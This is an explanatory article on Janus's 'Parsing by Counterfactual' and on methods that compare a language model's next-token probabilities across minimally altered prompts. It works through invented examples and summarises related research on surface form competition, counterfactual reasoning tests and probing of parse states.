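# Janus's "Parsing by Counterfactual": comparing GPT-3's token probabilities across altered prompts

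## Janus, GPT-3 and next-token probabilities

"Parsing by Counterfactual" is a blog post by Janus, a pseudonymous writer known for early work on large language models, the programs that produce text by predicting it. It describes a way to find out what a model has understood from a text without asking it. The method is to alter one part of the text, leave the rest alone, and see how the model's predictions for the next word change. Janus used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in mid-2020.

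"Parsing by Counterfactual" appeared on Janus's site, generative.ink, in about 2021, though nothing outside the site confirms the date. No readable copy of the text was found, so the explanation here is based on a description of the post and on Janus's other writings, and the worked examples are not Janus's. StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset*, a public collection of writing on AI safety, used the site as a source and may hold a copy.

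Asking GPT-3 a direct question about a story tests both the model and the wording of the question. The original GPT-3 had learned only to continue documents, so it answers with whatever tends to follow such a question in its training text. A wrong answer might mean that the model lost track of the story, but it could just as well mean that the prompt looked like the kind of document in which people answer badly. Janus ran into a version of this problem with number-sorting. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, the introduction to a printed collection of Janus's posts, reports that GPT-3 sorted a list better when the prompt looked like a programming tutorial demonstrating Python's sort function, and that prompts of this kind beat the results in OpenAI's own release paper. Sorting doesn't test reading comprehension, but in both cases the result depends partly on the wording of the prompt.

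### Janus's early work with GPT-3

Janus began using GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, at first through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on the model. Janus later got access to OpenAI's API, which lets a programmer's code send the model a prompt and get text back. According to the *Preface*, Janus spent hundreds of hours with the model, and the ideas on the blog came from that experience.

People could learn a lot about GPT-3 in those months by experimenting by hand. *GPT-3*, a long collection of early writing experiments, gives the model's size as 116 times that of its 2019 predecessor, GPT-2, and describes people steering the raw model with prompts alone, without further training. Janus published reports on such work mostly on generative.ink. A LessWrong post, *Link to "Language models are multiverse generators"*, notes that several of them never appeared on that discussion forum,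 where readers found Janus's best-known essay, "Simulators".

The work also produced a tool, Loom, which generates as many continuations of a prompt as the user wants and arranges them as a tree. The user can pick a branch, generate again from there, and return to earlier branches at any time. The code's public page, socketteer's *loom*, calls it an "experimental tree-based writing interface for GPT-3". People used it for fiction, and Janus's own stories made with it involved heavy selection. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, from September 2022, quotes a passage in which characters seem to work out that a machine is writing them, then calls it a "rigged demo" because Janus had chosen among many branches and the post quoted the best parts.

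That candour matters for anyone who wants to learn about the model from its output. A striking passage may be typical or the best of two hundred attempts. Readers can't tell which from the passage alone, but they can from the probabilities behind it.

### Tokens and their probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often whole words with the space before them and sometimes parts of words or punctuation marks. GPT-3's vocabulary had 50,257 tokens. Given a prompt, the model computes a score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, called the next-token distribution. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the prompt, and runs the model again.

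Given the prompt "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too", a capable model might produce probabilities something like those below, which are invented.

| Next token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| big | 0.62 | −0.48 |
| large | 0.21 | −1.56 |
| small | 0.09 | −2.41 |
| heavy | 0.03 | −3.51 |
| tall | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| all others together | 0.04 | |

The log-probability in the last column is the natural logarithm of the probability. A value of 0 would mean certainty, and every drop of about 2.3 divides the probability by ten. Researchers prefer logarithms for two reasons. Very small probabilities become manageable numbers, and multiplication becomes addition. Suppose the vocabulary has no single token for "bulky" and the model must write it as "bul" and then "ky". If the first piece has probability 0.004 and the second, given the first, 0.95, the word has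 probability 0.004 × 0.95 = 0.0038. In logarithms that is −5.52 − 0.05 = −5.57. The same rule gives the log-probability of a whole sentence:

log P(t₁, …, tₙ | prompt) = Σ log P(tᵢ | prompt, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The total is the sum of each token's log-probability, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A grammatical sentence can have a very low total because it is long or because few people would have reason to write it. Hu, Wilcox, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that it is not obvious what we can learn from such totals about a model's knowledge of grammar.

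In ordinary use, the program usually prints "big", and the user learns only that the model can finish the sentence sensibly. The table also shows how probability is split between the two readings of "it". "Big" and "large", which make sense if "it" is the trophy, have a combined probability of 0.83. "Small", which makes sense if "it" is the suitcase, has 0.09. The model therefore strongly favours the trophy reading without ruling out the suitcase, and we can see this without asking the model what the pronoun refers to.

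A user could estimate some of these probabilities by sampling repeatedly, but this takes many samples, while the distribution gives them all after a single run of the model. With 100 samples, the estimate for "small" has a standard error of √(0.09 × 0.91 / 100), or about 0.029, so a result from 6 to 12 per cent would be unremarkable. Reducing the error to one percentage point takes about 820 samples. Rarer tokens may never appear. The chance that 100 samples contain no "tall" is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

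Sampling also depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature 1 the program draws tokens at the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the leading candidates, and at 0 the program always takes the top token. A temperature of 0.5 has the effect of squaring each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1, which in the example raises "big" to about 88 per cent and cuts "small" to under 2 per cent. The model's own probabilities stay the same, so someone judging by its outputs at this setting would greatly overestimate the probability it gives to the trophy reading.

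Loom's "block multiverse" display shows the probability distribution directly. The user writes a prompt, and the program plots possible continuations as blocks. Clicking on a block "renormalizes" the plot, so that it shows probabilities within that branch alone. If "big" has probability 0.62 and a full stop follows it with probability 0.70, the pair takes up 0.43 of the original plot, and the full stop takes up 0.70 once the user clicks on "big". The user can also enter a real continuation of the text, which Loom colours black, to see where it falls among the alternatives. The display's name comes from an analogy with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which one present leads to many futures with different weights. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, also treat a model as a "multiverse generator" and build a framework for writing with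 AI on that idea, drawing on what they call several months of testing interfaces for GPT-3.

"Counterfactual" seems to mean different things in Loom and in Janus's "Parsing by Counterfactual". Loom has keys for stepping through "counterfactual tokens", which appear to be the other tokens the model might have produced at a given place in the text, with the prompt unchanged. In the post, the counterfactuals are altered prompts, and the method compares GPT-3's token probabilities for the original and altered versions.

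### Base models

GPT-3 was first released as a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Companies make assistants such as ChatGPT by training a base model further, partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly. This extra training changes the model's token probabilities as well as its tone. Astral Codex Ten gives an example from 2022. When asked for a random number, the older GPT-3 gave varied responses, some of them failures. The newer version, trained on human feedback, nearly always answered the same prompt with 63, and most of its other answers were 66. A small change to the prompt's wording made it settle on a different number.

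The display showed a 36 per cent probability for 63, but the model produced it more often than that. The post does not explain the gap. A temperature below 1 could explain it if the display showed the probabilities before the temperature adjustment. The model could also have reached the same answer another way, such as by producing a line break and then the number. Either way, the probability of one token at one position is not necessarily the probability of an answer.

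Base models suit Janus's purpose better than assistants do, because their probabilities are predictions about how a document continues. If a change to the document shifts those probabilities, the shift is fairly straightforward to interpret. With an assistant, the same shift may come from what raters liked. Janus later drew on the fact that base models are trained to predict text for a general account of them as simulators, systems that can imitate many different processes that produce text.

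### Who could see the probabilities

OpenAI's API and its Playground, a web page for trying out models, showed outside users part of GPT-3's distribution: the most likely tokens at each position, normally the top five. In the trophy example, a user would have seen the five named rows but not the remaining 4 per cent. The API could also return log-probabilities for text the user supplied, as *GPTed blog post part 1* describes. A user could therefore find the probability of "wide" after the trophy prompt by adding "wide" to the prompt and reading its value, even if it ranked below the top five.

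The proofreading tool GPTed is a small example of using that second feature to get information from a model's predictions that its answers did not contain. According to vgel.me's *GPTed launch*, the tool's creator had asked a GPT model to correct some prose and got back a duller version, with "but they had none" changed to "but they were out". GPTed instead used the log-probabilities of the writer's own words to find the surprising ones, and left the writer to decide whether to change them.

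The top-five list was enough for some real research. *′ petertodd’’s last stand* describes a year's work on odd tokens that GPT-3 could not repeat properly, including a program built to draw trees of the model's attempted spellings from the five leading candidates at each step. The post also shows how much an output can hide about the model's underlying probabilities. In early 2023, a prompt asking a GPT-3 version called davinci-instruct-beta to repeat one such token produced an insult every time. By the end of the year, the insult appeared in about 3 per cent of runs, and the model repeated the token as asked in the other 97 per cent. A second prompt had produced a strange spelled-out sentence about a world of madness. Its ending had changed by late 2023, but one could still rebuild the old sentence by mostly taking the top candidate and occasionally another from the top five. The post infers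 from this that the model had changed only slightly. It cites no public explanation from OpenAI.

The episode is a problem for anyone relying on old GPT-3 results, because the model's behaviour changed while its name stayed the same, and later users could not return to the earlier version. Even at temperature 0, where the output should be fixed, the madness prompt gave two different outputs about equally often in early 2023. A plausible reason is that the top candidates were nearly tied, so tiny numerical differences between runs could change which one ranked first.

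OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* gave about six months' notice that the older completion models, including the four original GPT-3 sizes (ada, babbage, curie and davinci), would stop working on 4 January 2024. Their replacements, babbage-002 and davinci-002, were different models with different probabilities, so nobody outside OpenAI can now exactly repeat a measurement on the original GPT-3. Readers can only take a published number from that time on trust or compare it with a similar test on another model.

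The replacements did not last long either. Microsoft's *Legacy models* lists both as retired from its Azure cloud service in January 2025. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* gives 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date on OpenAI's own service. The suggested substitutes, gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-5-mini, are not base models. Customers' fine-tuned versions, which are copies with extra training for a particular use, were due to be shut down on 23 October, according to OpenAI's *Deprecation notice*.

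Access to log-probabilities varies among newer hosted models, even those from the same company. *logitloom* (2025), a tool for exploring trees of tokens much as Loom does, recommends DeepSeek's V3 model because its API returns log-probabilities, and advises against DeepSeek's R1, whose API does not. It is more reliable to run a model whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, are free to download. The user's computer then calculates the full distribution, with no top-five limit, and the model stays the same for as long as the user keeps the file. Loom now supports this, and its instructions use an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 as the example.

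## How comparing altered prompts works

The user changes a prompt in one chosen place and runs the model on both the original and the altered copy. The user then compares the probabilities the model assigns to the same tokens in each.

For a token t, an original prompt c and an altered prompt c′, the probability contrast is

Δ(t) = log P(t | c) − log P(t | c′)

A positive contrast means that the token is more likely after the original prompt than after the altered one. A contrast of 0.69 means it is about twice as likely. If the continuation is several tokens long, the user adds up the tokens' log-probabilities under each prompt before subtracting.

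Take the prompts "The vase fell onto the tile floor. It was" and "The vase fell onto the pillow. It was", with these invented probabilities:

| Next token | Tile floor | Pillow | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| broken | 0.40 | 0.08 | 1.61 |
| fine | 0.05 | 0.30 | −1.79 |

The tile floor makes "broken" five times as likely as the pillow does, and "fine" one-sixth as likely. A second formula combines the two results by comparing the odds of rival tokens a and b:

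log [P(a | c) / P(b | c)] − log [P(a | c′) / P(b | c′)]

The odds of "broken" against "fine" are 8 to 1 with the tile floor and about 0.27 to 1 with the pillow. They differ by a factor of 30, or 3.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

The two-token version is often safer. Because all the probabilities must add up to 1, a token can lose probability just because a third token gained it. For example, the pillow might make "lying" a likely next word, which would lower the probabilities of both "broken" and "fine". A higher score for "lying" doesn't by itself change the odds between the other two. A model turns its scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. That sum is the same for two tokens after the same prompt, so it cancels in their ratio, and the log-odds are the difference between their scores.

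Linguists make a related comparison with minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ slightly, one grammatical and the other not. The changed word in a minimal pair is part of the string being scored, so a rare word can lower the total. In the vase example, the changed words are in the context, so even if "pillow" is rarer than "tile", its own probability isn't included in the total.

### Janus's use of the comparison

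Janus recommended a form of this comparison in a guide to writing prompts for GPT-3, adapted from the second half of Reynolds and McDonell's 2021 paper, *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. For tasks with a known correct answer, Janus suggested tracking the probability of that exact answer while changing the prompt, to learn which parts of the prompt help and which do harm. The changes could include adding examples or altering the format.

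Sampling may not reveal an improvement when right answers are rare. If a rewording raises the probability of the right answer from 0.001 to 0.01, most batches of fifty samples will contain no right answers, but the log-probability rises by 2.3.

The guide also makes a series of small changes to a translation prompt, though without giving probabilities. The first version is "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence, and GPT-3 most often fails by continuing in French. Adding a line break after the sentence makes English more likely. Changing the instruction to "Translate this French sentence to English" helps further, as does putting the French in quotation marks. The most reliable version labels the original "French:" and ends with "English:", so hardly anything except a translation could reasonably follow.

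Reynolds and McDonell found that GPT-3 could do significantly better on a task when the prompt contained no solved examples than when it contained several. They suggest that examples in such cases mostly help the model locate a task it has already learned. Janus's guide reports that accuracy at sorting lists fell with each example added after a description of the task.

### Why a baseline is needed

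The probability of an answer depends on how well it fits, how common its wording is, and how many other ways there are to say the same thing. For example, "computer" and "PC" may be equally good answers to a question, and each takes probability from the other. Researchers call this surface form competition.

When synonyms split the probability, comparing one word across prompts can be misleading. Imagine a third prompt in which the vase falls from a tenth-floor window onto concrete, again with invented numbers. "Shattered" rises from 0.15 with the tile floor to 0.50, while "broken" drops from 0.40 to 0.25. Looking only at "broken" would suggest that the longer fall made damage less likely. Adding the two probabilities shows that damage became more likely, rising from 0.55 to 0.75. The ratio of "broken" to "fine" would also show this if "fine" fell from 0.05 to 0.01, because the ratio would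 rise from 8 to 25.

One correction goes by the name of domain conditional pointwise mutual information. It scores each answer y by how much the question raises its probability above the level it has in a general prompt of the same kind:

score(y) = log P(y | question) − log P(y | general prompt)

This is a probability contrast in which the altered prompt omits the specific question, so an answer that would be likely after almost any question scores low. The method consistently outperformed both uncorrected scores and an earlier calibration method on a variety of multiple-choice datasets with all the GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. It adjusts for how likely each wording was to begin with but doesn't combine the probabilities of synonyms, so in the window example the user would still have to add the probabilities of "broken" and "shattered".

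Subtracting a common baseline from both sides doesn't change a comparison of the same token across two prompts, because the baseline cancels. But the baseline can still show which prompt is responsible for the difference. If "The vase fell. It was" gives "broken" a probability of 0.30 and "fine" 0.06, the odds are 5 to 1, which is fairly close to the 8 to 1 for the tile floor and far from the 0.27 to 1 for the pillow. The predictions with no surface mentioned already resemble those for a hard surface, so most of the 3.4-nat contrast comes from the pillow. Someone who looked only at the original pair could easily have attributed it to the tile.

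A second kind of baseline is an edit that should not matter. Almost any change of wording moves the probabilities a little. If replacing "tile" with "stone" shifts the log-odds by 0.2, a shift of 3.4 from another edit is clearly more than the usual effect of rewording, but a shift of 0.3 might not be.

### Parsing a sentence by changing its words

In linguistics, parsing a sentence means working out how its parts fit together. Altering a prompt can help with this if the user changes each word in turn and records which later words become more or less likely. The invented values below are the contrasts for three later words in the sentence "Anna put the vase on the shelf because she liked it," with the rest of the sentence unchanged.

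| Change | she | liked | it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna → Tom | 4.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| vase → vases | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| shelf → table | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The large values connect "she" with "Anna" and "it" with "vase". No word's probability depends much on "shelf". A single run can return the log-probability of every word in a supplied text, so filling the whole table would take one run on the original and one for each change.

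Such a map can miss links between words. It shows only how earlier words affect later ones, because GPT-3 predicts each token from the text before it. In "My sister Anna put the vase on the shelf because she liked it", changing "she" can't affect the probability of "Anna". Repeated information can also hide a link. Changing "Anna" to an ambiguous name such as "Sam" may barely change the probability of "she", because "sister" still indicates a woman. The user would have to change both words to see the effect, and a sentence of 11 words has 55 pairs to try.

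The score also depends on the replacement. The contrast for "tile floor" and "broken" is 1.61 when measured against "pillow", but it might be close to zero against "stone floor". One way round this is to average the token's probability over many replacements, weighted by how likely each one is in that place. If tile and pillow were the only possibilities and equally likely, the average probability of "broken" would be 0.24. The tile floor's score would then be log(0.40/0.24), or 0.51, and the pillow's would be −1.10. By Bayes' rule, each score also measures how much more or less likely that surface becomes once we know that the vase was broken. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use Bayes' rule to score how far each input token pushed a model towards each word of its output. Their method works for any model architecture.

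Whether this kind of map counts as a parse depends on how well its links match grammatical ones, and often they won't. For example, "tile" affects the probability of "broken" because vases tend to break when they fall on tile, but grammar doesn't link the two words. Statistical dependence between words, as estimated from large language models, matches linguistic dependency more loosely than people had supposed.

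Cao, Kitaev and Klein (2020), in *Unsupervised Parsing via Constituency Tests*, came closer to real syntax by changing sentences in different ways and checking whether the results were acceptable. They used an old test for whether a group of words forms a unit, or constituent. In "The vase on the shelf fell", replacing "The vase on the shelf" with "it" gives "It fell", which is a good sentence, but replacing "shelf fell" gives "The vase on the it", which is not. Their program applied a set of such transformations to the possible spans of a sentence, and a neural network trained without human grammar labels estimated whether each result was acceptable. The program then combined these estimates into a score for each span and chose the binary tree with the highest total.

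Cao and colleagues then used the trees to improve the network, which in turn produced better trees. After this refinement, the method scored 62.8 F1 on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of sentences with trees drawn by human annotators. This was 7.6 points above the previous best published result. F1 combines the share of proposed units that are correct with the share of correct units found, and 100 is perfect agreement. Their method judges whether a changed sentence is still acceptable, while the word-by-word map records how the change affects later words. A series of acceptability judgments can recover nested phrases, but the map yields only links between pairs of words. Some of those links, such as the one between "she" and "Anna", do not appear in a syntax tree.

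### What Janus called "counterfactual parsing"

Janus's prompting guide uses the phrase "counterfactual parsing" for a different procedure. GPT-3 did better on some problems if it could write out its reasoning before answering, but a program then had to find the answer in a text of unpredictable length that might not state one. Janus's method measures, at each position in the text, how likely the words "Thus, the correct answer is" are to come next. The program inserts those words where that probability peaks and lets the model finish the sentence.

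Suppose the log-probability of the phrase is −13 after GPT-3 has listed the options, −9 after it has ruled out two of them, −3 after "That leaves C." and −8 once it has begun another sentence. The peak is recognizable only once the values start to fall, so the program would go back and insert the phrase after "That leaves C." The phrase will also be more likely at the end of any sentence than in the middle of one, so a user might compare its log-probability with that of another opening, such as "Next, consider".

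"Parsing" here has the programming sense of getting text into a form that software can use, and the inserted words are counterfactual because the model didn't write them. The phrase is so close to the title of "Parsing by Counterfactual" that the post may well be about this procedure and not about altered prompts. The two share some arithmetic, since both score the same words after different preceding text, but Janus's procedure changes that text only by adding to it, not by editing what is already there.

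### Other meanings of "counterfactual"

Researchers also use the word "counterfactual" for tests of whether a model can reason about an imagined case. A typical question describes how rain and a sprinkler affect the ground, then asks whether the ground would be wet if it were the dry season instead of the rainy season. The model's reply is either right or wrong, but such tests can also use probabilities. One test describes a world in which cats are vegetarians and compares the log-probabilities of "cabbages" and "fish" as the food people would give them. It includes a real-world version and a baseline for the model's existing preference between the two words. The calculation is much like the one for the vase, but each vase prompt presents its fall as something that happened, without asking the model to suppose anything. Only the person comparing the prompts treats one as the alternative to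 the other.

"Counterfactual probing" changes the model's internal state instead of the prompt. *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (2022) describes training classifiers to predict a partial parse of a sentence from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing text. The researchers then used the classifiers to alter the hidden states and see whether the model's behaviour changed. This requires access to the hidden states, which users of GPT-3's API never had.

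"Counterfactual" can also refer to a change in one particular piece of generated text. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) ask how a model's story about a Captain Lyra would have gone if the model had named her Captain Maeve. If the model simply runs again with the new name, the story will differ partly because of the name and partly because sampling is random. To separate the two effects, Chatzi and colleagues keep the randomness fixed. Their method treats sampling as adding a random number to each token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, this picks tokens with exactly the model's probabilities. The program can then change the name and reuse the same random numbers.

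In the vase example, log-probabilities can be used as the scores. If the random numbers are 1.0 for "broken" and 0.2 for "fine", and those for all other tokens are too low to matter, the tile prompt produces "broken" and the pillow prompt produces "fine". If the number for "broken" is 2.0 instead, both prompts produce "broken". So a vase that broke on the tile would have survived on the pillow in the first run but not in the second, even though the probabilities, and therefore the probability contrast, are the same in both runs.

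The answer also depends on how the sampling works, which the probabilities alone don't determine. A sampler could lay the tokens end to end between 0 and 1, give each a length equal to its probability, and pick the one where a random number lands. If "broken" comes first, then "fine", then everything else, 75 per cent of the runs that gave "broken" with the tile would have given "fine" with the pillow. If "fine" comes first and "broken" last, none of them would. Both orderings give every token its correct probability under both prompts. One way to get a single answer is to assume that the sampler adds noise to the scores. Comparing altered prompts doesn't require such an assumption, because it doesn't involve working out what would have happened in a particular run.

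## What a change in probability shows about the model

It is tempting to read the vase comparison as evidence about what the model has inside it. The argument would run like this:

1. The two prompts differ only in the surface the vase lands on.
2. The odds of "broken" against "fine" differ between them.
3. So the model is sensitive to the surface.
4. So the model represents the surface.

The edit to the prompt almost certainly caused the measured difference in odds. The model's weights stay the same between runs, so apart from tiny numerical differences, nothing else could have changed the probabilities. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) describes giving a model an input as literally causing its output. On the paper's simplest account of a counterfactual prompt, anyone with access to the model can find out what it would have produced by running it on that prompt.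 It is harder to tell exactly what the edit changed and what the result shows about the model's internal workings.

### What else an edit changes

Replacing "tile floor" with "pillow" makes the landing softer. It also shortens the sentence, moves the scene from a kitchen to a bedroom, and replaces words that often appear near breakages with one that often appears near sleep. Any of these changes could affect the probability the model gives to the vase breaking. Tone can also affect it. Saying the vase "took a tumble" makes the story sound comic, and vases may break less often in comic stories.

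A control edit changes a suspected side effect and leaves the target alone. To test the effect of the bedroom setting, the user could have the vase fall onto a marble hearth beside the bed. Paraphrases show whether the result depends on one choice of words, but they can add problems of their own. "A pillow broke the vase's fall" puts "broke" into the prompt, which could itself shift the odds. Using many items reduces the influence of any one item's quirks. If ten unrelated pairs of hard and soft surfaces all shift the odds in the expected direction, chance would produce that about once in a thousand tries. If all the soft surfaces are bedding, however, the ten pairs can't separate the effect of softness from that of the bedroom setting.

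Word association is the most stubborn side effect, because words for hard surfaces tend to occur near words for damage. One remedy is to keep both surfaces in every prompt and change only which one the vase lands on. "The vase rolled off the pillow and landed on the tiles" and "The vase landed on the tiles after rolling off the pillow" describe the same event with a different surface named last. Swapping the surfaces gives two more prompts. The log-odds of "broken" against "fine" might then be as follows, with invented numbers:

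| | "tiles" named last | "pillow" named last |
|---|---|---|
| Vase lands on the tiles | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Vase lands on the pillow | 0.2 | −1.2 |

Landing on the tiles adds 2.2 whichever word comes last, and naming the tiles last adds 1.4 wherever the vase lands. Someone who compared only 2.4 with −1.2 would find a difference of 3.6 and might attribute all of it to the landing, including the 1.4 that comes from naming the tiles last.

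### Vegetarian cats

The test with the vegetarian cats shows how much word association alone can affect a model's predictions. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023) used 128 items from an earlier experiment on human readers and generated another 10,720 from templates. For each item, they compared the probabilities that five models gave to an imagined-world word, such as "cabbages", and a real-world word, such as "fish". The table shows how often each model gave the imagined-world word the higher probability in the generated items.

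| Model | "If cats were vegetarians" | "Because cats are carnivores" | No context | "If cats were vegetarians", then "In reality" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 53.7% | 29.5% | 31.5% | 51.9% |
| GPT-3 | 71.3% | 2.5% | 14.7% | 28.0% |
| BERT | 34.2% | 14.3% | 35.2% | 39.4% |
| RoBERTa | 61.4% | 26.5% | 47.2% | 57.3% |
| MPNet | 66.9% | 15.6% | 36.6% | 58.1% |

"Cabbages" is the right answer only in the first column of results, and all five models chose it more often there than after the sentence about carnivores. In the last column, the prompt still contains "vegetarians", but the next sentence begins "In reality", so the answer should be fish. Only GPT-3 changed its preference by much. The other models' preferences shifted by less than nine points, and BERT's shifted the wrong way. Their preference for cabbages seems to have come largely from the word "vegetarians" rather than from an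 ability to follow the premise.

GPT-3's success was also uneven. On the smaller set, "In reality" lowered its figure only from 68.8 to 56.2 per cent. The version tested was text-davinci-003, which was further trained on human feedback, so the result doesn't transfer directly to the base model Janus used.

In a follow-up, Li and colleagues replaced the cat with "the pet", so that knowledge about cats couldn't help. In a later sentence beginning "In fact", GPT-3 should favour fish after "If the pet had loved vegetables" and cabbages after "Because the pet loved vegetables". It preferred fish in 34.8 per cent of the "if" items and 27.3 per cent of the "because" items, a small gap in the right direction. Adding "rather than meat" doesn't change the right answers, but the figures rose to 48.5 and 47.0 per cent. With "instead of meat" placed earlier in the sentence, they fell to 28.5 and 33.8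 per cent, and the gap reversed. The presence of a related word and its distance from the end of the prompt mattered more than the difference between "if" and "because".

Li and colleagues also argue that firmer knowledge of the real world helps a model override that knowledge, because their measures of the two correlate across items at between 0.61 and 0.91. But both measures subtract the log-probability of the real-world word from that of the imagined-world word, one without the context and the other with it. The positive correlation could simply mean that a word that is likely without the context stays likely with it.

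Word association has remained a problem in newer models. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) studied 35 base models, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2. The hardest comparison paired a possible but odd sentence ("The cure for the disease was discovered by the guest") with an impossible one that replaced "guest" with "medication", a word related to "cure" and "disease". Every model they tested on such pairs gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. In the Pythia family, accuracy on these pairs never rose above chance at any model size, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, or at any stage of training, though it generally improved on easier pairs.

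The model assigns probabilities to text, and few people write about guests discovering cures, so a low probability for "guest" doesn't show that the model treats the event as impossible. Word frequency also affected the results, with the models doing better when the possible word was common. Comparing a word's probability across prompts would cancel out its general rarity but not its associations, which change with the prompt.

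A test question can also contain its own answer. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) asks in which country the Eiffel Tower would stand if Paris were in Italy. A model could answer "Italy" by setting aside the fact that Paris is in France while keeping the fact that the tower is in Paris, or it could simply repeat the only country in the question. A version with "In reality" would help to distinguish reasoning from repetition.

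### When the probabilities do not move

If an edit seems to have no effect, the user may have measured the wrong words. *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* gives an example from GPT-2. After "Even though the band performed", the words "the party" have to start a new clause, as in "the party went on". After "Even though the band left", the party could instead be what the band left. Changing "performed" to "left" made continuations like "went on" less likely, as expected, but did not change the probability of continuations that treat the party as what the band left. Someone who measured only the second kind would have concluded that the verb had no effect on GPT-2's predictions.

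One remedy is to choose several target words in advance. Another is to compare the whole distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of the probability contrasts over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities after the original prompt:

D = Σ P(t | c) Δ(t)

The divergence between two distributions is zero only if they are identical. For the tile floor and pillow prompts, treating every word except "broken" and "fine" as a single outcome gives a divergence of 0.49 nats. Separating the other words could raise that figure but not lower it. The calculation needs the full distribution, not just the top five tokens, and a control edit for comparison.

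A model can give two prompts the same next-token distribution and still retain the information that distinguishes them. After "The vase fell onto the pillow. Then Anna", the next word is probably a verb whatever the vase landed on. The difference may appear only when the text returns to the vase, so a fairer test would add "picked it up. It was" to both prompts and compare the next-token probabilities after that.

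### Asking the model instead

Asking a model directly avoids having to choose target words, but it can underestimate the model's abilities. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared direct questions with probability measurements on three sizes of Flan-T5 and three OpenAI models. One experiment used 395 pairs of sentences such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". They compared the probabilities of the two final words, and separately asked the model which word was more likely to come next. Other experiments tested how well the models predicted the last word of a sentence and judged grammar.

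Reading the probabilities nearly always gave the best results. The two methods generally agreed less as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a failure to answer correctly does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge, because the model also has to process the question and report a judgement. They add that OpenAI removed access to one model's log-probabilities for arbitrary tokens two days before a conference accepted their paper.

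Newer models handle such questions much better. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found both methods accurate across 21 open models. They also tested whether a model's answers predicted its own probabilities better than a nearly identical model would, and found no evidence that they did. A model that answers correctly may therefore not be reporting its own probabilities.

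*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) found cases where asking a model works better than comparing its probabilities. It tested whether 17 instruction-trained models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families can match emphasis to context. If someone asks who Phil gave a book to, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a natural reply and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is not, though the words are the same. Across 282 such pairs, each with eight styles of emphasis, comparing probabilities gave better-than-chance results in every model. Asking which sentence was better worked poorly in small models, but some larger ones did far better that way, with the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 reaching 95.3 per cent.

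Pasternak suggests that models rarely add emphasis unprompted, so both sentences are unlikely and the comparison between them is noisy. To test this, Pasternak marked the stressed words with random strings of symbols. Accuracy fell more for the probabilities than for the two-way question, and the number of cases in which the question did significantly better rose from five to twelve. This is a reason to score ordinary words when comparing altered prompts, and to keep any unusual wording in the context. When Pasternak removed the context, the larger models still scored slightly above chance, so some of the answers could be inferred from the sentences alone.

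### From sensitivity to representation

If the vase comparison passes all these checks, and the odds change with the landing surface however the user words the story, then the model must represent the surface in a weak sense, because its output couldn't differ unless something in its computation did. A huge table that listed a prediction for every possible prompt would also represent the surface in this sense. People usually mean that the model has an internal state standing for where the vase landed, and that many later predictions depend on that state.

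Altered prompts can support the stronger claim indirectly. If the pillow also makes "thud" more likely than "crash", and makes a continuation in which Anna fetches a broom less likely, a single shared state is a simpler explanation than three separate associations. But these results don't show that such a state exists, or where it would be in the model.

Counterfactual probing can test for an internal representation of syntax because it changes the model's activations without changing the text. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, did this with BERT, a model that fills in missing words. In one of their sentences, "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", "were" fits if the boy and the dog are both falling, and "was" fits if only the dog is.

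They first trained probes, small networks that estimate a sentence's grammatical tree from BERT's activations. They then adjusted the activations in small steps until a probe's estimate matched the reading they wanted. Finally, they ran the altered activations through the remaining layers to see whether BERT's predictions changed.

Across 243 sentences of this type, pushing the activations towards the plural reading made plural verbs more likely. The increase was significant in layers 6 to 14 with the best probe, which estimated how far apart words are in the tree. Probes that estimated each word's depth in the tree were also accurate, but editing the activations with them had no consistent effect.

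In a version of BERT trained further to answer questions, the probes could also recover grammar from the activations, but editing those activations had only small and inconsistent effects on the model's answers. Tucker and colleagues say this suggests, but does not prove, that a model can encode a sentence's structure without using it for its task.

*Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* applies the method to GPT-2, which processes text from left to right, as GPT-3 does. The researchers changed the verb in the sentence about the band. They also kept "left" and edited the model's activations towards one reading or the other. The probe that worked best tracks a partial parse as a stack of unfinished pieces. At the most responsive layer of the small GPT-2, the edit made continuations like "went on" about eight times as likely on average. The paper also gives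 this as 3 nats, but a factor of eight is 3 bits, or about 2.1 nats. Edits based on two other kinds of probe didn't have the expected effect. The researchers call their effects small in absolute terms.

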